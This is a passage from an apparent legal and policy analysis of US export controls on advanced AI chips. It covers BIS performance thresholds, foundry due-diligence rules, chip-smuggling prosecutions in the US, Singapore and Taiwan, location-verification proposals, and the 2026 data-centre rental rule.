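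BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in AI chips. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds. Since January 2025 a foundry or packaging firm must presume that any logic chip made with roughly the 16-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. That covers phone processors as well as AI accelerators. Under the January text, the company could overcome the presumption in three ways:

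- A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as "authorized", states that the chip's TPP and density are below the thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm on a BIS list attests to the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The H100 exceeds both limits, with 80 billion transistors. The foundry can estimate a chip's count by multiplying the area of its silicon by the maximum number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process can fit 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 150-square-millimetre chip has at most 15 billion, well below either limit.

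BIS chose these measures because a foundry knows its own manufacturing process and can check the transistor count with the packaging firm, whereas the customer may lie about the chip's performance. The rule shifts the burden of proof much as the 1917 American provision on ships "manifestly built for warlike purposes" did, but its presumption covers far more innocent goods, such as phone chips, which do not look like weapons.

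Under the November 2026 rule, a foundry generally can no longer rely on a low transistor count to avoid the controls if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of several restricted country groups or one of the five newly controlled countries. The National Law Review advises foundries to recheck the locations of both the designer and its ultimate parent for every design customer. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the change as closing a fast track that Chinese companies could exploit through shell companies in third countries, and reports fears that it will hurt South Korean foundries and packaging firms.

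With this change, who designed a chip and where they are based can matter more than the chip's measured capability. BIS accepts a designer's statements about its chip only after vetting the designer. For example, a Singaporean company with an ordinary phone processor now needs BIS approval, or its foundry must treat the processor as a data-centre chip.

### The item's power or its designer's purpose

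Many older entries on the control lists define an item partly by what it was designed for, and defendants have repeatedly disputed what that wording means. In *United States v. Lachman* (2004), two executives had sent an Indian defence laboratory the control panel for a hot isostatic press, a high-pressure furnace that can help make rocket components. The rules covered presses above a certain size and controls "specially designed" for them. The defendants argued that the phrase meant designed exclusively for a controlled press, and their panel could also run an uncontrolled one.

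The First Circuit rejected that reading and their claim that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague. If an innocent second use were enough to remove an item from the list, manufacturers could avoid the control by making their equipment more versatile, which would defeat the purpose of regulating dual-use goods.

BIS has since given "specially designed" a long definition. It starts with the item's properties but releases some parts if documents written during their development show that the maker also intended them for uncontrolled products. The definition settles some arguments, but it makes control depend partly on the designer's intentions again, which a company with poor records may be unable to prove.

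*United States v. Wu* (2013) concerned who decides whether an item meets such a description. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei had exported American electronics to China, including phase shifters, which are used in radar. They argued that the rules were too vague for them to know what was on the munitions list. The First Circuit disagreed, partly because the government had to prove that they knew their conduct was unlawful. But it threw out their convictions on two counts involving the phase shifters, because the trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's determination, made after the exports, that the parts were on the list. The jury should have decided that itself.

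Prosecutors in a chip case would still have to prove to a jury that the H200 falls within 3A090, but a numerical threshold makes this easier because an expert could do it with a data sheet and a short calculation. The jury in *Wu*, by contrast, needed evidence about what a radar part was designed to do.

Whether a chip meets a numerical threshold can still be disputed. Yi-Chi Shih, a Los Angeles engineer, obtained custom microwave chips through an associate who posed as a domestic customer, according to Courthouse News' *Guilty Verdict in Scheme to Send Military Tech to China*. The control covered amplifiers "rated for operation" at certain frequencies and power levels. "Rated" can refer to the performance a designer specifies or the performance the device can achieve, and a custom chip has no public data sheet to resolve the question. In *United States v. Shih* (2023), the Ninth Circuit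 rejected the defence's narrower reading and held that the evidence supported the jury's verdict on the export charges.

3A090 leaves less room for this argument. TPP is the maximum "theoretically possible", and BIS assumes that the rate is the highest the manufacturer claims in its literature, so designing a powerful chip for less demanding use does not lower its TPP. The phrase "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" could still cause a *Lachman*-style dispute over a chip with a TPP below 4,800, for example if its maker sells it as a graphics card but knows that most buyers install it in server racks.

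### What a defendant must know about the chip

A capability trigger doesn't require the government to prove the supplier's purpose, but in a criminal case the defendant's knowledge of the capability may still matter. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Federal law required owners to register machine guns, which it defined as weapons that fire more than one shot with a single pull of the trigger. Police found parts in Harold Staples's rifle that allowed it to do this. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he owned it.

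The registration law did not mention any state of mind, and the trial judge told the jury that Staples did not have to know every feature that made the gun subject to regulation. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that many Americans lawfully own guns and that a prison sentence of up to ten years was too severe for someone who did not know what his gun could do. The government had to prove that Staples knew of the features that made his gun a machine gun, but not that he knew about the registration law.

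Suppose a freight worker handles crates that the reseller has labelled as gaming cards, and he believes the label. By analogy with *Staples*, he lacks the knowledge needed for a crime based on the chips' capability. The reseller can't claim the same defence just because it never calculated a TPP. If it knew that the crates contained H200s and that H200s are powerful Nvidia data-centre processors, a jury could conclude that it knew the relevant facts. The prosecutor would also have to prove that it acted wilfully, as in any criminal case under ECRA.

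### Whether thresholds work

The clearest advantage of a threshold is that officials can check a chip against it before export. The January 2026 policy requires an independent laboratory in the United States to examine samples from each shipment to China and confirm the chips' specifications. This testing can't show whether the customer will keep an H200 or resell it, so a threshold works best when the licence requirement covers every shipment to a destination, as it now mostly does for Malaysia.

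Critics cite the A800 and the H20 as proof that companies will always design chips to fall just within the limits. The chips are partly evidence that the control works, since a manufacturer that must slow its product to sell it is complying. Matching the combined TPP of the 1,000 chips in Johor would take about 6,700 H20s and much more electricity and networking equipment. The A800 supports the critics better because its processor was as fast as the original chip's, and BIS took a year to respond. The H20 also shows how a single measure can misjudge a chip that is slow at training but good at running finished models. Adding a memory bandwidth measure, as BIS did in January 2026, helps with that problem but gives designers another limit to design to.

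Whether the threshold should rise as chips improve depends on its purpose. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and by October 2022 it was selling a gaming card, the RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300. The 2023 rule restricted that card, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. If the aim is to keep a lead over China, a fixed threshold soon becomes too low, because it restricts chips that no longer provide an advantage. If the aim is to deny a particular military capability, the threshold need not rise as consumer cards get faster, because a chip that could help design a weapon in 2022 can still do so in 2026. BIS has given both reasons for its controls, which makes it hard to say when the 4,800 threshold should change.

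BIS can change the threshold quickly because ECRA lets it issue rules without first asking for public comments. BIS (2023) argued that a six-month delay to the October 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. But moving quickly can leave the agency unprepared to explain its rules and can lead to drafting errors. One commenter who had dealt with BIS shortly after the October 2022 controls appeared complained that it did not seem ready to advise the public on its own rule. In one paragraph of the January 2025 foundry rule, BIS told companies to presume control for chips "below" 30 billion transistors, although its explanation made clear that it meant chips above that number. Within a month, BIS published a correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that revised the 3A090 entry.

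Lawful buyers bear much of the burden. A Malaysian hospital that wants H200s to analyse scans needs the same licence as a front company, because the threshold applies to both. The usual reply is that an honest applicant can explain its plans to BIS. BIS expected the January 2025 foundry rule to produce only 375 extra licence applications a year, but that estimate excludes sales that suppliers abandon because they find the rules too complicated. One commenter on the 2022 controls warned that many small and medium-sized firms, and even large multinationals, might restrict legitimate trade out of caution.

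The reply is weaker for chip designers who cannot use the ordinary exemptions. Holland & Knight notes that companies headquartered in Israel cannot become "authorized" designers, so those without approved status faced disruption as soon as the November rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers in Taiwan and many allied countries an extension until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, and applying keeps them authorised for another 180 days. An Israeli start-up gets no such grace period, even if it has no Chinese customers and keeps good records.

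## Chip smuggling: charges and detection

A prosecutor can prove from a data sheet that an H100 is a controlled chip, but it is much harder to prove that a defendant knew the chips were going to China and knew this was illegal. The Justice Department has announced four large prosecutions over smuggled Nvidia chips since November 2025. In all four, the evidence of knowledge consists mainly of lies about the customer, the goods or the destination.

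### Four American prosecutions

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never dealt in real estate and served as a front for buying chips. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors describe four shipments. Two, totaling 400 A100s, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

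Ho faces four counts of violating ECRA, and there were four consignments, which suggests that prosecutors charged the two they stopped as attempts. They allege that the defendants knew they needed licences, never applied for one, lied about the destination and received more than $3.89 million from China. According to the indictment, Ho, Li and Chen found customers in China and then ordered the chips (Fortune, 2025). If a jury accepts this account, the plan was fixed before any goods left the country, as *Quincy* required.

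Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million wired from China. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that Hsu travelled to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect one consignment, then sent paperwork that called the chips "Computer Servers", and that the chips went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without a licence. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. The US attorney, quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), said that the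 authorities had kept about another $100 million worth from going overseas.

The department announced Hsu's plea in December 2025 together with accusations against two other men. Fanyue Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on chips in American warehouses with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts. Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, with conspiring to violate ECRA. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the relabelled chips not to mention China. After officials detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed a false story about the customer that might get it released.

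The largest case, in New York, concerns servers made by the Californian company Super Micro, which is not a defendant. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department alleges that a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants and others allegedly used encrypted messages to discuss delivery addresses in China and how to hide the plan from Super Micro's compliance staff.

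Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate the export rules, conspiring to smuggle, conspiring to defraud the United States, and obstruction, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea proves nothing against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, although Sun could become a witness. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives 2 November 2026 as Liaw's trial date. Patel's (2026) *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* reports that the court has since moved the trial to March 2027, but no court paper or larger outlet has confirmed the change. Chang was still a fugitive in October.

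The latest case is against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, whom the FBI arrested on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order of about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors say Lui knew about the export controls and helped give the manufacturers false papers, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. They also cite more than $176 million that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade in ten months of 2024, which is unusual because the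 sender normally pays the shipping company (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026).

### Agreements more often than exports

The table gives the charges as the authorities announced them and, for Hsu and Sun, the offences they admitted.

| Defendant | Conspiracy counts | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ho | 2 | 4 ECRA violations, 3 smuggling, 9 money laundering |
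| Raymond | 2 | 2 ECRA violations, 1 smuggling, 7 money laundering |
| Li | 2 | 1 ECRA violation, 1 smuggling |
| Chen | 2 | 1 ECRA violation, 1 smuggling |
| Hsu | None | Smuggling and "unlawful export activities" |
| Gong | 1 | None |
| Yuan | 1 | None |
| Liaw | 3 | None |
| Chang | 3 | None |
| Sun | 3 | 1 relating to obstruction of justice |
| Lui | 2 | 1 smuggling |

Ten of the eleven defendants faced a conspiracy count, and four of those ten faced no other charge. Apparently only the Florida defendants face counts of violating ECRA itself. KEDT describes Hsu's second offence as "unlawful export of information", so it was probably the separate crime of filing false export information (13 U.S.C. 305). In New York, prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China, but they charged conspiracy rather than the exports themselves.

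Prosecutors lose little by charging conspiracy, because conspiring to violate ECRA carries the same maximum sentence as a violation. The evidence is also easier to obtain. To prove a completed diversion, a prosecutor may have to trace particular servers to an address in China, where American investigators cannot freely inspect them. For a conspiracy charge, investigators can mostly get the purchase orders, false customer statements and bank records they need. American evidence rules also let prosecutors use one conspirator's statements against the others if the statements were made to advance the plan. The email in the Lui case could test that rule, because telling a Malaysian official that every server went to China does not obviously advance the plan.

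Conspiracy and smuggling charges also cover quantities too small to meet a threshold set for whole clusters. The 400 A100s in the Florida case have a combined TPP of about 2 million. Lui's order came to about 3.4 million if the 27 servers held eight H100s each, a common arrangement. Both figures are well below the 12 million in the new data-centre rule, but shipping even one such chip to China requires a licence.

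Prosecutors bring the cases in which someone left evidence, so the pattern doesn't show that intent is easy to prove. A smuggler who put nothing false in writing might never appear in the table.

### What the false papers prove

A seller who writes "Kuala Lumpur" on a packing list while planning to deliver to China shows that he knows the real destination. He probably also knows that the law forbids the delivery, which is what "willfully" requires. The date of the lie matters too, because a seller who lied when he placed the order had settled the plan before the goods left. An operator in Johor who ordered servers honestly in March and decided only in July to sell them to Shenzhen would not have lied in the order.

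Lies told after the shipment are weaker evidence of what the sender intended. Yuan's alleged cover story would show that he wanted to mislead officials, but a person may also lie out of panic about a shipment he thought was lawful when he made it. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging the later lie as a separate offence, as they did with the obstruction count against Sun.

A false description may also have another explanation. Someone who labels a crate of $30,000 chips "computer parts" may be worried about thieves, and the defendant in *Pulungan* was trying to evade an embargo that had already ended. Replacing Nvidia's labels with a nonexistent company's is harder to explain innocently.

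The destination on the shipping papers mattered more when Lui allegedly shipped his servers than it would now. Suppliers did not then need a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, so the shipment was unlawful only because of the plan to send them on. Most such shipments now need a licence, so a prosecutor could use a similar packing list to prove that the seller needed one. The prosecutor would use the emails mainly to show that the seller acted wilfully.

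### Deceiving the supplier

Singapore's home affairs ministry, quoted in Mint's *Big update on NVIDIA-Jensen Huang fiasco*, says the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore has instead prosecuted people for allegedly lying to suppliers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports fraud charges against executives of a group of companies called Aperia. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. A separate defendant, Li Ming, allegedly pretended to work for a company called Luxuriate Your Life and told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out.

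Prosecutors need not prove that any chip reached China to convict the defendants. After the first charges in February 2025, the authorities did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said in AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips* that anyone who had lied in Singapore about the final destination had already committed an offence there.

The offence still depends on intent. According to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*, two defendants told suppliers that the servers would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". That statement is about the future, so a buyer who meant it at the time but later changed his mind would have broken a promise without lying. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, is contesting all 11 charges against him, and his lawyers want the authorities to consider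 the "regulatory flux" at the time (The Straits Times).

In November 2026 prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe with 41 counts of acquiring the proceeds of crime, one for each purchase that two companies made from Aperia. The companies bought 917 servers for more than US$100 million, and police allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's misrepresentations, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. This knowledge trigger does not depend on American export law. The servers cost an average of about $110,000, compared with about $280,000 for each of Lui's H100 servers. The lower price is consistent with the authorities' caution that not all of the 917 servers necessarily contained Nvidia chips.

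Singapore's approach fails when the authorities cannot prove the false statement. Police investigated the former chief executive of Megaspeed, which Washington blacklisted in November 2026, over possible inaccurate declarations about servers. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. The investigation of the company continues.

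On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted senior managers at several firms for allegedly illegally selling Super Micro servers to buyers in China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants, but Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, reports nine and says they include Nvidia and Super Micro staff.

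Such allegations complicate a case based on deceiving the supplier. If a manager at the supplier knows where the servers are going, the defence can argue that nobody deceived the company. The New York prosecutors avoid this problem by alleging that Super Micro's co-founder and his associates misled its compliance staff. The Amplifier Research case also raised the question of whether an employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

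### Inspections and informers

American officials sometimes visit a foreign customer to check that goods are at the documented location and that the customer is using them as declared. BIS calls such a visit an end-use check, or a post-shipment verification if it follows delivery. BIS carried one out at Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Singapore authorities say they learned of American interest in the company only then.

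According to the New York prosecutors, the defendants in the Super Micro case prepared for inspections by staging thousands of dummy servers, which were nonworking replicas of the real machines. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. By the time of a later Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express dates to December, the real servers had already left for China. A surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

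An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers can be fooled with spare boxes and stickers. Switching on a random sample of the chips and having them perform a calculation would be harder to fake. But even a perfect inspection in August could not have stopped the servers that allegedly left in April and May. Inspections after delivery detect completed diversions, and they deter further diversions only if the customer expects the inspector to notice.

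Informers can reveal the plan earlier. An anonymous tip started Singapore's investigation, and the people who pack unmarked boxes or label dummy servers know more than an inspector will learn in a short visit. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations to BIS. As introduced, the bill offered informers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. At those rates, if the reseller in the Johor case paid the maximum penalty of $60 million, an employee who had reported it could receive between $6 million and $18 million.

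Whistleblower rewards suit an intent trigger particularly well because an insider can hand over the messages in which the parties planned the sale. But they also give the insider a reason to wait, since a larger completed sale may bring a larger fine and so a larger reward. A reward for reporting a planned shipment would have to be based on something other than the value of chips already shipped.

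### What a location signal proves

Congress is considering bills that would require location trackers on some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The main bill is the Chip Security Act. A tracker needs to be hard to spoof, and satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre. One proposed method instead measures the time a message takes to reach the chip and return.

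A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. A reply after 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 750 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

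A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it into another machine in Johor. But the dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed this test regardless of their labels, because they had no chips to sign a reply.

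Suppose the 1,000 chips in Johor respond quickly to location checks every day from April to September. They have not gone to China, so nobody has unlawfully reexported the hardware. But the laboratory in Beijing has been training its model on them remotely since June, and the checks can't detect this because they don't show who has logged in.

Suppose that twenty servers stop responding in July and their chips then reply to a server in Hong Kong within a millisecond. The chips must be within 150 kilometres of Hong Kong, and all the land in that range is in China. If the reexport was unlicensed, the violation is complete, and BIS can prove it without an inspection. But the signal doesn't show who sent the servers or when they decided to. If the servers reached Shenzhen a week after delivery to Malaysia, somebody probably had a buyer before they left California, but if they arrived after two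 years, the operator may just have been selling old equipment.

The supplier learns more from the signal about future shipments than about past ones. Once the reseller learns that its customer's servers are in Shenzhen, it can hardly deny being aware of a high probability that the next batch will go there too. A location rule gives suppliers knowledge they now lack, which may be why some would prefer not to have the rule.

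A missing response is the hardest result to interpret, because a chip may stop responding when smugglers have packed it in a crate or when a cable has failed. Officials could treat a missing response as a reason to inspect. If the law presumed diversion instead, an operator with a broken cable would have to prove that it had not diverted the chip.

### Three bills in the defence package

Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act with two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. The main rule in each bill applies regardless of a party's purpose.

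| Bill | Main rule | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Exported advanced chips must allow someone to verify their location | Capability |
| AI Overwatch Act | Advanced chips for countries of concern, including China and Russia, need a licence, and Congress can review the approval | Capability and destination |
| Match Act | US allies must stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Type of equipment and destination |

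As introduced, the Chip Security Act also used a knowledge trigger, requiring a licensed exporter to notify BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was not at its declared location or had gone to another user. The Match Act applies earliest, before there are chips to smuggle, because it concerns the machines that make them.

The House version of the AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to give congressional committees at least 30 days' notice before approving certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. Because the president can veto such a resolution, Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wanted. The White House has added provisions aimed at Chinese access to American chips through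 overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied against parts of the package in September. They argued that overly broad restrictions could push China to develop its own chips faster, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained all three measures, but the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable.

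On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills in the final text. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who also said that the bills had changed very little. Both houses must still pass the package and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century.

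## Covert training on rented computing power

A Chinese laboratory that can rent the chips it wants abroad has little reason to smuggle them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. According to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*, they leased the capacity from non-Chinese owners, and the practice had grown since the United States restricted sales of the H20 that April. The companies had little need for secrecy because the law appeared to allow these leases. Large rentals now need a licence, so a company that can't get one has a reason to hide who is training a model, or for whom.

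### Why renting escaped the older rules

In 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR. WilmerHale quotes its reason, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". An engineer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Johor sends data and instructions and receives results, but no controlled item moves.

The headquarters-based requirement of 2023 did not change this advice. It covered chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, but did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that rented it from a Malaysian owner. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips. In *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the law firm Sheppard attributes this largely to data centres serving China.

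BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 addressed a separate gap, the purchase of chips by overseas subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the 2023 licence requirement covers subsidiaries of D:5 companies wherever they operate. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy H200s, but could apparently still rent them from a nearby data centre without one.

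### The data-centre rule

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, combines a capability trigger with a knowledge trigger. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the goods are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, D:5 companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions are unavailable.

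The authorities don't have to prove that anyone trained a model or had a military purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the threshold on the grounds that this much computing power could, for example, help develop weapons or coordinate cyber-espionage. The rule is also based on access rather than use. If the Beijing laboratory rents 1,000 H200s and leaves them idle, it still has access to 15.8 million TPP.

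Purpose also matters in an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what each customer sees. The licence requirement does not apply if the data centre provides the computing power only for such a system and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Under the definition in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

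The exception offers an obvious way to hide training. A laboratory could claim that it uses its 1,000 chips to recommend shoes, then train a chatbot on them at night. The exception would stop applying as soon as training began, but the operator would have to notice the change.

### What 12 million TPP can train

A tenant renting H200s, each with a TPP of about 15,830, crosses the 12 million threshold at 759 chips. A tenant with 700 would have a total of only 11.1 million. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, a tenant crosses the threshold at 334 chips, which takes 42 eight-chip servers.

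To estimate what 758 H200s can do in a year, multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed they achieve and the seconds in a year:

758 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The peak speed is Nvidia's 16-bit figure without sparsity. The 40 per cent utilisation allows for time that chips spend waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s in 2024.

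Under a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 758 H200s could perform in eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. It used H800s, whose processor is nearly the same as the H200's, so 758 H200s would need about five months to do the same training.

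A laboratory could therefore train a model that was competitive two years ago while staying within the threshold, but it could not match the largest recent training runs. The same 758 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the scale at which the withdrawn control on model weights began to apply.

The threshold limits computing power at any one time, not the total over a year, so a tenant with 700 chips can keep training for as long as it likes. In the invented case, the laboratory's 1,000 chips perform only about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations between June and August, a third of what a smaller cluster could lawfully perform in a year.

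### Linked sites and indirect customers

A laboratory could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its order between two sites. If it rents 600 H200s in Johor and 400 in Singapore, the first site provides 9.5 million TPP and the second 6.3 million. BIS adds these together if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The total is then 15.8 million TPP, and the supplier needs a licence.

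The definition works best when one company runs both sites. If the laboratory rents from two competing companies and connects the machines with its own software, the facilities may operate together for that one tenant even though neither operator arranged it. It is arguable whether this makes them linked. Each operator might also honestly believe that it was supplying less than the threshold amount, and so lack the knowledge that section 744.24 requires.

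Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power available to separate Chinese tenants in one building. For example, two unrelated companies with 500 H200s each have access to 7.9 million TPP apiece and 15.8 million together. If the operator must add them up, accepting the second tenant creates a licence requirement that neither tenant would have created alone. Adding them up makes little sense if the concern is one laboratory's training run, but more sense if BIS wants to limit China's total access.

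The rule also covers computing power provided through an intermediary. In the preamble, BIS includes a customer outside the D:5 countries that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them or provides models to such a company. A Singapore shell company that passes its logins to users in Beijing is clearly covered. The rule's application is less clear when a Singapore start-up trains a translation model for its own customers and later supplies it to a Chinese bank, because the bank never had access to the chips. On a literal reading of the preamble, the data centre that rents chips to the start-up may be providing computing power "for" the bank.

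The buyer also cannot avoid the control by putting the chips inside foreign-made equipment. The EAR's de minimis rule normally exempts some foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American content. A reexporter can't use that exemption here if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the equipment for the restricted purpose.

### A data centre that will not answer

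Suppliers must ask a foreign data centre, among other things, whether anyone in a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the operator will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited end use. The supplier can avoid this presumption only by resolving the problem before proceeding.

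An operator may have an innocent reason for refusing to identify its tenants, such as a confidentiality clause in its contract with a bank. The supplier might satisfy BIS by having an independent auditor check the tenants without revealing their names. If nobody can check them, the supplier must apply for a licence or give up the sale, even if every tenant is Malaysian.

The presumption is much less useful in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume the intent the prosecution must prove. A prosecutor could show the jury that the reseller ignored a refusal to answer, but would still have to prove that the reseller acted wilfully. The presumption matters mainly for licences and civil penalties, although civil liability for a shipment under this section still depends on the supplier's knowledge.

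### A new tenant after delivery

The rule still applies after the chips are delivered, because BIS treats switching them to the prohibited end use as a transfer (in-country). Whoever makes that switch needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that it will need a licence for such a change, according to the National Law Review (2026). The warning makes it easier to prosecute an operator that was honest in March but rents the cluster to the laboratory in July, because the operator would struggle to claim that it did not know the rental was unlawful.

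If a data centre was already providing D:5 companies, including Chinese ones, with a "significant volume" of computing power before publication, BIS gives it 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. It must have the licence, not just have applied for it, by 17 February 2027. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to cover anything above 12 million TPP.

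It is also unclear what law such an operator would break by continuing. If the rental began in May 2026, the chips' end use changed before the rule existed. It did not change again on 19 November and will not change on 17 February. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that the licence would overcome. BIS threatens these operators with "future export restrictions", which suggests that it expects to withhold later shipments rather than penalise the continuing rental. That threat could be enough to deter a business that replaces its chips every few years.

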